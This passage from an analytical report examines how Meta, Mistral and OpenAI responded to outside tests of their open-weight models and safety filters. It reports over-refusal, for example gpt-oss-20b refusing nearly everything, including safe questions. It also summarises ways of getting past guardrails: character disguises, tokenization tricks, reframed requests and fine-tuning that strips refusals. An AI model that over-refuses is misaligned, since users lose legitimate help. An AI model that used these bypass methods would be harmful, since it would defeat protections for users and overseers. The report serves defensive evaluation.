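Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), at the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, tested the first Prompt Guard more widely in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. They altered the characters in 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks in twelve different ways. On average, Prompt Guard missed 70% of the altered injections and 73% of the altered jailbreaks. Microsoft's closed filter, Azure Prompt Shield, did about as badly, missing 72% and 60%, so the weakness was not unique to Meta's filter and did not result from publishing the weights.

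Prompt Guard performed much better when the researchers disguised attacks by changing the words. It missed about 3% of those injections, the lowest rate of the five filters in that test, and 13% of the jailbreaks. Its main weakness, which Meta set out to fix, was handling unusual text.

According to Mindgard's *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025), the company informed Meta on March 11, 2025, and published its findings on March 13. Meta released Prompt Guard 2 the following month. Mindgard's disclosure probably came too late to have prompted the repair, so Robust Intelligence's report is the more likely cause.

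The same paper contains evidence that public weights can help attackers against filters whose weights are private. The researchers used a different company's open filter to work out which words in an attack mattered most, then used that information to attack Microsoft's closed filter. For injections, this raised the success rate of seven out of eight methods by 1 to 10 percentage points.

Tests of Prompt Guard 2 suggest that the repair was only partial. In June 2025 the security engineer Adam Chester reported simple alterations that still got attacks past it. *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) also showed that an attacker could exploit the filter's new way of splitting text to get through an attack that an ordinary chat model still understood. Chester gave individual examples and did not measure how often they worked.

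Trendyol, a large Turkish online retailer, tested LlamaFirewall before using AI tools internally. According to *When the Firewall Fails* (Claremont Graduate University, 2025), a student's account of the tests, LlamaFirewall blocked about half of 100 injection attempts. Its check on AI-written code also approved a program with a well-known type of security flaw.

In the largest of these tests, in September 2026, Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.9% of ordinary injection attempts, far below the 97.5% that Meta had reported for jailbreaks. Part of the gap arises because Prompt Guard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped the separate injection label because it found the category too broad to be useful. Shire and Kim's six types of attack include subtler ones, such as false context that steers the model without giving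 it an order. They also left the threshold at its default setting, whereas Meta set it to allow 1% false alarms.

On 405 attacks with disguised characters, Prompt Guard 2 caught 32.4%, only slightly fewer than without the disguises. The disguises therefore seem to have had little effect on detection, whereas detection collapsed in the July 2024 test. This contrast is the best evidence that the repair helped, but it is indirect because these disguises differed from the kind Robust Intelligence had reported. Repeating the 2024 test would not settle whether the repair worked, because Prompt Guard 2 is not meant to flag a request merely for being harmful.

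Shire and Kim also measured false alarms on 1,472 harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, such as questions about computer security. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15.2% of them, while three filters that they had trained specifically on injections flagged between 38% and 47%. Those three caught nearly all ordinary attacks. Prompt Guard 2 is therefore towards the end of the trade-off where a filter raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

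In September 2026, Meta still offered the first version of Prompt Guard on Hugging Face, although it had described Prompt Guard 2 as a drop-in replacement. The old version's download counter stood at about 4.5 million. Automated systems account for many downloads on that site, so the figure doesn't measure how many products rely on the old filter. It does suggest that a fix in a successor release can fail to reach users, even for filters, which should be easier to update than main models because the people who run them want them to catch attacks.

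### gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, two months after gpt-oss and in the same two sizes. It classifies content under a policy that the developer writes. Cisco quotes OpenAI's announcement as saying that safety classifiers "have long been a primary layer of defense" for its own models and others. By that account, OpenAI was making an established practice available to others, and the release only coincided with the outside findings.

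Cisco also tested the filter in 2026, but as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against. Single-message attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against the larger version, compared with 7.2% against the ordinary gpt-oss model of that size. For attacks spread over several messages, the rates were 78.6% and 61.2%. The smaller filter also did worse than its ordinary counterpart on both kinds of attack. A model trained to judge content is therefore not automatically better at refusing requests, though the test did not measure how well the model filters. Cisco, which sells a competing security product, justified the test by pointing out that anyone who downloads the weights can use them as a chatbot.

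Mistral released Shieldstral, a filter with 3 billion parameters, in August 2026. The user writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image is safe to show to a child, and the filter returns a score between 0 and 1. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that products need different rules and that most filters have to be retrained to apply new ones. It mentions no outside finding about Mistral's models, so the grade is again "coincidence in time".

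Shieldstral ranked fourth of 35 filters in the comparison by Oblakov and colleagues, with an overall score of 0.742, well above both Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4. It took about 15 milliseconds per message, compared with 63 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 86 for Llama Guard 4. It also ranked fourth when the researchers counted only public tests. Its score on OR-Bench, the test of false refusals, was much lower, at 0.377 compared with 0.870 for the best filter overall. False alarms are the most likely cause, since the typical filter in the comparison wrongly flagged 58% of the hardest harmless prompts in that test.

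### Whom a filter protects

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to run the filter, whereas on a closed service the developer decides. Even a perfect filter would therefore not have changed the result of any experiment that removed a model's refusals.

A filter helps when the person running the model is not the person misusing it. A bank that builds a customer assistant on Llama, for instance, can check every message customers send. A hosting company can do the same for all the open-weight models it serves, and its customers can avoid the check only by running the model elsewhere.

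Prompt injection also fits this pattern, because the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. Muse Glimmer often followed hidden instructions in Meta's tests, so a developer building an email assistant on that model has good reason to add a filter for them. Meta argued in *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card for the first version, that less motivated attackers usually use common tricks that are easy to detect, and that a successful attack has to get past both the filter and the model. This is a reasonable case for an imperfect filter, but it is weaker against attackers who adapt, and Meta lists them among the limitations of Prompt Guard 2.

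Filters also protect companies that accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data left Llama 3.1 8B complying with roughly half of harmful requests. In Meta's English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers. If it did as well on the fine-tuned model's answers, about 16% of harmful requests would get a harmful answer instead of 50%. At the false-alarm rate in that test, the filter would also block about one in nine harmless answers, which might tempt a company to raise the threshold.

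## Outside tests of successive Mistral models

Mistral publishes very little about how it tests its models for safety, so most of the evidence about how it responds to outside findings comes from outsiders who tested successive releases. Their results suggest that its 2026 models refuse plainly worded harmful requests more often than earlier ones did, but a small change in a request's framing still gets past those refusals.

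### Mistral 7B and the 2023 criticism

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a torrent link. Paul Röttger, the lead author of XSTest, posted the model's answers to 178 questions. Some of the answers helped with violent and discriminatory requests. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* added the outlet's own tests. The model refused some violent requests but answered others that were very similar.

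Röttger objected most to Mistral's silence about safety, and told 404 Media that the company "either did not run any safety evals, or decided not to release them". After Röttger's posts, Mistral added a notice to the release page saying that the chat version had no moderation mechanism and that Mistral wanted to work with the community on guardrails. The notice disclosed what Röttger said Mistral should have disclosed at the start, but did not mention his criticism, so the grade for the documents is "matched change".

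Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch defended the model, saying "It was not a mistake," according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared a language model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware or ordinary software. He argued that the model should be able to answer anything, and that whoever builds an application should tell the model what to refuse, using tools that companies like Mistral should provide.

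Meta similarly argues that safety is a property of the whole system, but it also trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. Mistral 7B rarely refused such requests, so a person seeking harmful answers had little to remove.

### The safety prompt and the moderation service

Mistral offered the first tools within weeks. The model's paper, *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, October 2023), proposed a short safety prompt that developers could place before the user's request. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in Mistral's test, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of the quality of a chatbot's answers, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. With Llama 2's safety prompt, it fell to 6.38.

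Jiang and colleagues also used the complaint about Llama 2's false refusals to Mistral's advantage. When asked how to kill a Linux process, Mistral 7B gave the correct command with its safety prompt on, while Llama 2 refused with its own. But this was a single example, and they did not report how many harmless requests Mistral's prompt blocked, so readers cannot tell whether the perfect score on unsafe requests came with many false refusals.

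Mistral also had the model classify equal numbers of ordinary and hostile prompts as acceptable or not. Based on the published figures, it wrongly rejected about 4% of the acceptable prompts and let through fewer than 1% of the hostile ones. This was a good result for a model that Mistral had not trained as a filter, though the company had written the test itself.

Both tools address the criticism that the model answered harmful requests, and neither changed the weights. The paper does not mention the criticism, so the grade is again "matched change".

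In November 2024 Mistral added a moderation service that runs on Mistral's servers. According to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, the service uses a classifier based on the October 2024 version of Ministral 8B and covers nine categories of content. MLCommons tested the November 2024 version of Mistral Large in French with a moderation step on its answers. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* rates the combination "Very Good", the second-highest of five ratings. The rating supports Mensch's claim that application builders can make these models safe, but it covers the model and the moderation together. Mistral released its downloadable filter, Shieldstral, only in August 2026.

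### Enkrypt AI's tests of the Pixtral models

In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI tested two Mistral models that accept images, Pixtral 12B and the February 2025 version of Pixtral Large, for its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025). It wrote 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It turned each one into a combination of image and text designed to get past refusals, and people reviewed the answers. On average, 68% of the prompts produced harmful content, and the rate for the weapons prompts was 90%.

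Enkrypt AI also compared Pixtral with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and calculated that Pixtral was 60 times as likely to produce material on child exploitation. For weapons, the report gives the multiple as 40 in one place and 18 in another. If Pixtral answered 90% of the weapons prompts, the closed models answered just over 2% at a multiple of 40 and 5% at a multiple of 18, a difference of about five answers on 200 prompts. The multiples are therefore much less reliable than the 90%, although Pixtral did far worse than the closed models by either multiple.

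Enkrypt AI had a commercial reason to find problems. It recommended safety training, guardrails and continuous monitoring, and it sells products of this kind. The download page for its *Multimodal Mistral Safety Report* (2025) has a menu of services for detecting, removing and monitoring AI risks. This doesn't make the results wrong, but Enkrypt chose the prompts and, rightly given the subject, withheld nearly all of them, so outsiders cannot easily check how representative they were.

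Mistral told Euronews (2025) that it had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail, and pointed to its work with Thorn, a child-protection organisation. Thorn (2025) lists Mistral among the AI companies that had pledged to follow its principles for preventing AI-generated abuse material. The pledge, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, includes stress-testing models during development and reassessing those already on Mistral's platform. Mistral could update a hosted Pixtral model after such a reassessment, but not a downloaded copy.

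Mistral has since retired both Pixtral models. Their successors in the Mistral 3 family, released in December 2025, also accept images, but Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) reports no safety tests or refusal rates for them. Mistral acknowledged the report and promised to study it, but no published change followed. The grade is "no visible response".

### The May 2026 comparison

In May 2026 an independent tester compared several recent Mistral models with models from five other developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 8B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B. The tester used 30 prompts chosen to represent the categories in StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests. StrongREJECT's automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much real help it gave, and the tester read a sample of the highest-scoring answers to confirm they were harmful.

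Ministral 8B, from December 2025, refused 77% of the plainly worded requests. Mistral Small 4, from March 2026, and Mistral Medium 3.5, from April, refused between 93% and 97%, about as often as the other developers' models.

Thirty prompts leave a lot of uncertainty, so the table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for the rate each model would have on a very large number of similar prompts.

| Model | Refusals out of 30 | Rate | 95% interval |
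|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 23 | 77% | 59–88% |
| Lower-scoring 2026 model | 28 | 93% | 79–98% |
| Higher-scoring 2026 model | 29 | 97% | 83–99% |

The intervals overlap. If two models were equally likely to refuse, a gap as large as 23 refusals against 28 would appear about 15% of the time, and one as large as 23 against 29 about 5% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation because both 2026 models did well, while the 3B and 14B Ministral models did about as badly as the 8B. But every model was given the same 30 prompts, so an unusual selection of prompts would have affected all the results.

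The comparison also mixes release date with type of model. Ministral is Mistral's range of small models, and the tester had no newer Ministral to compare with the old one. Some of the improvement could come from differences between product lines.

The tester then put the same requests to the models in a very simple new framing, without tuning the wording. Every Mistral model's harm score rose to between 0.45 and 0.51. The other developers' models averaged about 0.04, and the highest score among them was 0.17, from Qwen3 8B. On the plain requests, Small 4 and Medium 3.5 had scored only 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.17 for Ministral 8B, so the new framing raised their scores more.

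Thirty prompts are enough to show a difference here. Even if the scores varied as widely as a scale from 0 to 1 allows, the margin of error on an average of 30 would be about 0.18, which would leave the Mistral models at no less than 0.27, still well above the others. The weakness also appeared in Mistral's own chat service, more in its fast mode than in the mode that reasons first. The tester reported this to Mistral.

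### Microsoft's figures for the same Ministral model

Three months earlier, Microsoft researchers had tested the same Ministral 8B with far more prompts. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about removing refusals, but the researchers first tested 15 unaltered models for comparison. These are some of the results for those 15 models, where higher numbers mean more harmful answers.

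| Unaltered model | SORRY-Bench (450 prompts) | StrongREJECT (313 prompts) | HarmBench (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B Instruct | 30.5% | 7.6 | 13% |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | 30.2% | 6.4 | 11% |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 50.5% | 11.3 | 37% |
| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | 75.9% | 25.0 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 2.2 | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.3% | 17.5 | 24% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.7% | 14.0 | 19% |
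| gpt-oss-20b | 13.2% | 0.2 | 0% |

The May comparison used the ordinary "Instruct" version of Ministral 8B. On SORRY-Bench, where 450 prompts give a margin of error of about four percentage points, it was close to Llama 3.1 8B and better than Qwen3 8B. On StrongREJECT, it did worse than Llama but better than Gemma and Qwen. By these measures, Mistral had nearly caught up with its peers before the 2026 models came out.

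The StrongREJECT results can be compared directly, but with some care, because the graders differed and the May test used only 30 prompts. Microsoft's 7.6 corresponds to 0.076 on the scale used in May, when the same model scored 0.17. With so few prompts, the true value in May could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.30, so the two results are compatible. The May tester mistook the 30.5% for a StrongREJECT result and took it as confirmation of the 77% refusal rate, but the figure comes from SORRY-Bench, which has different prompts. The result on the full StrongREJECT set suggests that Ministral started out safer than the May figures imply, and so later improved by less.

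The table also shows a large difference between models that Mistral released on the same day. The 14B model answered 30.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests in its ordinary version and 75.9% in its reasoning version. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B also answered far more than Meta's model, 69.8% compared with 26.4%. Either training a model to reason makes it refuse less, or developers do less refusal training on reasoning versions. A fair comparison of Mistral's generations therefore has to use the same kind of version each time.

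### Mistral's documents and the EU filings

Mistral has published little that explains the change in refusals. In its December 2025 index, Stanford CRFM gave Mistral Medium 3 no points for disclosing risk evaluations, outside testing before release, the effect of safety measures or the level of risk that would stop a release. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Mistral Large 3* lists no model card beyond a page that links to a company blog post. Several other links in the entry lead to pages about Mistral 7B, so the entry may be partly out of date.

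European law gave Mistral a reason to write more documentation. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement beginning a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can comply by following a voluntary code. Mistral said it would follow the code and Meta declined, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

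However, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk". The main threshold is 10^25 training operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Mistral's register for its Medium models does not mention systemic risk, and neither does *Mistral Large 3.0*, the equivalent page for Large 3. If those entries are complete, Mistral does not have to write a safety report on Medium 3.5 or Large 3. If it did write one, it would send it to the EU's AI Office, according to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, so the public might never see it.

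The law has led to public summaries of training data. In its summary for Ministral 3 3B, Mistral AI (2026) disclosed that it had trained the model partly on conversations from users who had not opted out and on material generated by Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an outside assessment, gave the summary 85 out of 100 for transparency. Even a good summary of training data may not show how often the model refuses harmful requests or why that rate changed.

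The Act is also a poor explanation for a jump between December 2025 and March 2026. Its rules already applied when Mistral released Ministral 3, and enforcement had not begun when it released Small 4 and Medium 3.5. Business customers are a more plausible cause, since a company choosing a model for its staff or customers is likely to try some plainly harmful requests first. If Mistral explained the jump, it would most likely do so in the announcements or model cards for the two 2026 models. An explanation that cited outside tests would raise the grade.

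### A better default with the same weakness

The stronger refusals are graded a "matched change", though the evidence is weak. Röttger complained in 2023 that Mistral's model answered plainly worded harmful questions, and the 2026 models mostly refuse them. But two and a half years separate the complaint from those models, the measured gain over Ministral could be partly due to chance, and Mistral has not linked the change to any criticism. The weakness to reframed requests is graded separately as "no visible response", because the newest models in the comparison were as vulnerable as the older ones.

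Five other developers' models, including one that Meta released in July 2024, withstood the same reframing almost completely, so Mistral could probably have trained its models to do so too. The lack of a remedy therefore can't explain this weakness, though it can explain why models remained vulnerable to having their refusals removed.

This pattern would likely result if Mistral had trained its models mainly on plainly worded requests, which are the easiest to collect and the first that customers or journalists try. It could also arise if Mistral valued models that follow a user's framing closely and accepted the safety risk. Either way, the change helps people who make a harmful request by accident and companies that deploy the model without a filter. It does little to stop someone willing to rephrase a question, which doesn't require access to the weights.

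In May 2026, a tester who used only plain requests would have concluded that Mistral had fixed the problem. Mistral retired Large 3 in October 2026 and replaced it with Large 4, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025). Outsiders can now repeat both tests on Large 4.

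## OpenAI's attack on its own model before releasing gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it published a measurement of what the model could do once someone had retrained it to comply, which Meta and Mistral had not done for their models. OpenAI removed the model's refusals and trained it further to be as dangerous as possible, citing outside research on removing refusals as a reason for the test. This is the best-documented response by any developer to those findings. It changed how OpenAI tested the model but did not make the refusals harder to remove.

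### Why OpenAI tested an altered model

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI began by criticising how other developers had tested open-weight models. Google, for Gemma, and Meta, for Llama 3, had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. This tests only the released version, but a determined attacker can fine-tune the model first. The criticism was slightly unfair to Meta, which had also run experiments in which people planned attacks, though it reported none that used a retrained model.

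As evidence, the OpenAI team cited several studies, including Yang and colleagues' October 2023 experiment on Llama 2-Chat and a 2024 paper led by Qi. The team wrote that this was why it had looked for the upper limit of misuse when preparing gpt-oss. Because the team made this link itself, the grade for OpenAI's tests is "stated response".

The outside studies may not have been the only reason for the test. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI said the test followed from its "longstanding views" that testing should cover the ways people could modify an open model. It had already made versions of closed models, such as ChatGPT agent, that did not refuse requests. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the work, OpenAI also had early results from the same kind of attack on its closed model o4-mini. The cited research was also not entirely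 external, since Wallace had co-written one of the papers.

### The assumed attacker and the two comparisons

OpenAI's method, which it calls malicious fine-tuning, has two parts. The first removes the model's refusals to reveal abilities they were hiding. The second trains the model to be as capable as possible in one dangerous field, to estimate how much an attacker could add to its abilities.

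Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. Volkov had removed Llama 3 70B's refusals for less than $2.50, so OpenAI was preparing for an attacker with a far larger budget than the one in the removal experiments. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best training methods.

OpenAI also assumed that this attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That assumption depends more on the attacker's expertise than on their budget. Training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models and the one OpenAI attacked, took 2.1 million GPU-hours, according to the model card. At $2 an hour, that would be about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. This estimate leaves out the cost of failed experiments and staff.

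OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI attacked gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. It left out self-improvement because the model was far below the threshold in that field and OpenAI did not expect fine-tuning to raise it that far.

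OpenAI then compared the altered gpt-oss with two kinds of existing model. The first was its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High, so an altered gpt-oss that did no better than o3 should also be below High. The second was open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. If one of these was about as capable as the altered gpt-oss, releasing gpt-oss would add little to what was already available. OpenAI put more emphasis on this second comparison than in its earlier releases because it could not intervene after publishing the weights.

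### Results in biology

Training gpt-oss not to refuse brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% without lowering its score on a difficult science exam. The effect was largest on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the maliciously fine-tuned version scored above the experts' 20%.

The table gives the results for the fine-tuned model on OpenAI's four biology tests.

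| Test | Expert mark | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | 20%: passed | Lower | Level with all three |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual: passed; 80% for the experts' most common answers: not reached | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab protocols | 54%: not reached | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
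| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4%: not reached | Lower | Clearly above all three |

OpenAI ran four more tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks and tried by hand to get dangerous answers from it. SecureBio judged the model less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

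The altered model was close to o3 in biology, so the conclusion that it was below High is only as reliable as the same conclusion about o3. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. At the time, o3 had beaten the expert scores on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the conclusion depended heavily on that test. An outside reviewer recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap, and added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also scored below the experts. The evidence that both models are below expert level therefore comes from two tests of practical laboratory skill.

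The comparison with open-weight models has a different weakness. OpenAI found that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, but this finding relied partly on two models that had only just come out. OpenAI had first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally better than R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released during the testing, and OpenAI's follow-up tests showed that they were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues recognised the danger in this reasoning, warning that a series of releases, each adding little, could carry open models to a high level of risk, and that developers should also consider absolute risk.

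The comparison was unfair to gpt-oss in one respect. The team did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with those models.

### Halving some of the biology data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about biology. It reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had trained on the full datasets. They removed o4-mini's refusals too, so that refusals would not affect the scores.

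The two models did about equally well in biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect on these tests. The team saw one consolation in this, which was that an attacker might gain little by putting the missing half back. But they also noted that their test might have underestimated the danger because an attacker could train the model further on the filtered documents. The comparison used two different models rather than two copies of one model trained with and without the data, so it could have missed a small effect. It also provides little evidence about removing nearly all such material, a defence that other researchers have tested.

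### Results in hacking

Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The main test was a set of professional-level puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program. The original gpt-oss never refused these, so removing its refusals didn't help. Training it on hacking raised its score by less than the margin of error and left it 3 percentage points below o3. No model, including o3, completed an attack in any of five simulated computer networks without hints.

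The team also tried other ways to raise the model's score, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles. A well-funded attacker could afford that many when privately searching public code for flaws, but so many failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. These problems had little to do with hacking, which explains why training on hacking helped so little. A model that is better at long tasks in general would also be better at these attacks, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss does not extend to the more capable models that have followed it.

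OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They also listed reasons they might have missed the model's full ability, including small training sets, simple tools and noisy tests. Most of their biology questions were harmless substitutes for the real task.

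### METR's review

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method as outside reviewers. They saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the fine-tuning, and questioned the team for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

METR made 17 of the recommendations and reports that OpenAI counted nine of those as adopted. Its own table adds up to eight.

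| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more dangerous ability out of the model | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 0 |

The difference probably arises because METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High and considered that request only partly met. OpenAI still made substantial changes. It corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models, retested all of them on the new version, and reported more clearly when a model had failed because it refused.

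The mitigation row matters most for whether outside findings make models safer. It contains METR's only proposal for reducing the danger instead of measuring it, and OpenAI did not adopt it. METR had given the proposal low priority. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines for the review had included mitigations, but the final version covered only ways to draw out dangerous abilities and test for them.

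Those guidelines also excluded anything that would take more than 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It also did not consider cases in which, for instance, a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for its own research and publishes the result. The developer of a closed model could refuse such a customer, but anyone who alters gpt-oss can start from someone else's improvements.

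Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The reference concerned how OpenAI had followed up on the request for clear criteria.

When METR raised that request again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see how the altered gpt-oss compares with o3, but they cannot check how far either model falls short of High.

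### What changed, and what did not

The outside findings led OpenAI to assume, when it tested a release, that people would remove the model's refusals, and to ask whether the model would be acceptable without them. Gade, Lermen and their colleagues had asked developers to test models this way in 2023. OpenAI's test went further by also giving the model specialist training.

OpenAI also warned in the model card that attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to bypass its refusals and that the company could not then revoke access. The Muse Glimmer card, published a year later, has no such warning. The gpt-oss card does not cite the removal studies, so on its own it counts as a "matched change".

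There is less evidence about the release decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI postponed the model indefinitely in July 2025. Aidan Clark, who worked on the model, explained the caution: "This one can't be deprecated." The concern was about open weights in general, so the delay only coincided in time with the outside research. OpenAI did base its later decision to release the model partly on the malicious fine-tuning results, so outside research had some influence on that decision. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what result would have stopped the release.

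The grade for the refusals in the weights is "no visible response". OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resist hostile prompts but described no attempt to make its refusals survive retraining. Its own test removed nearly all of them. That test used OpenAI's staff and equipment, so it does not show how easily others could do the same, but later experiments on the smaller gpt-oss-20b suggest that it takes very little effort. Microsoft (2026) found that minimal further training made the model more permissive in every category of SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that harmless data can also weaken the model's refusals.

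OpenAI's approach is defensible if nobody knows how to make refusals permanent, because a company that cannot prevent an alteration can at least find out how dangerous the altered model would be. But the test supports releasing the weights only while models remain below the danger threshold. Above it, the developer would have reason to withhold them unless someone had found a safeguard that survives retraining. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High threshold, and wrote that continued safe releases would probably need new methods, including ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks.

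They also hoped that other developers would copy the test. A year later, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Meta's 2026 framework requires a similar test on paper. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommended treating such tests as a necessary step before any open-weight release and extending them to ways of altering a model other than fine-tuning.

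### What outsiders found after the release

On the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a contest with a $500,000 prize fund for finding new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It attracted more than 600 entries. Holistic AI (2025), a company that sells tools for overseeing AI, was one of ten winning teams and received $50,000. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices*, noted that the rules rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. Researchers had shown two years earlier that fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals, so the contest gave entrants little reason to work on that.

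Most outside testers found it hard to get harmful output from the unaltered model with ordinary prompts. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, spent about 15 hours on gpt-oss-20b and judged it exceptionally robust to prompt-only jailbreaks. This agrees with the model card, in which both gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. The team also noted user complaints that the model was too cautious to be useful, much like those about Llama 2.

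*The Safety Divide*, a study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, found gpt-oss-20b so cautious that it refused nearly everything, including questions that a model could answer safely. ADL gave 17 open-weight models ten prompts about antisemitism, weapons and similar subjects, ran each prompt ten times, and combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a score from 0 to 1. gpt-oss-20b scored highest of these models at 0.99, followed by Microsoft's Phi-4 at 0.84. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 0.75. Because gpt-oss-20b refused so much, ADL treated it as an outlier and left it out of most of its results.

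The scoring favoured refusals and relied partly on keywords, and ADL calls the study exploratory. More importantly for open weights, ADL tested the models as released, a practice Wallace and colleagues had criticised. The score of 0.99 for gpt-oss-20b therefore does not show how the model behaves after someone alters it.

Attacks designed for models that reason about safety rules worked better. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), gpt-oss almost never complied with direct requests, and older attacks worked at most about 30% of the time. One new attack succeeded against gpt-oss-20b more than half the time on average, and gpt-oss-120b was more vulnerable to the new attacks. The contest, ADL and the Chicago team all tested gpt-oss-20b, so their results may make the two models look more robust than they are. In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), Lin, Lu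 and colleagues also found several ways gpt-oss-20b's reasoning went wrong under hostile conditions, with severe consequences.

OpenAI had itself disclosed one relevant weakness in the model card. It had trained gpt-oss to follow instructions from the company running the model over conflicting ones from a user, but both models were generally worse at this than o4-mini. A company that tries to block a jailbreak by adding instructions may therefore have less success with gpt-oss. Attackers can fine-tune gpt-oss, but OpenAI pointed out that developers can also fine-tune it to resist the jailbreaks they encounter.

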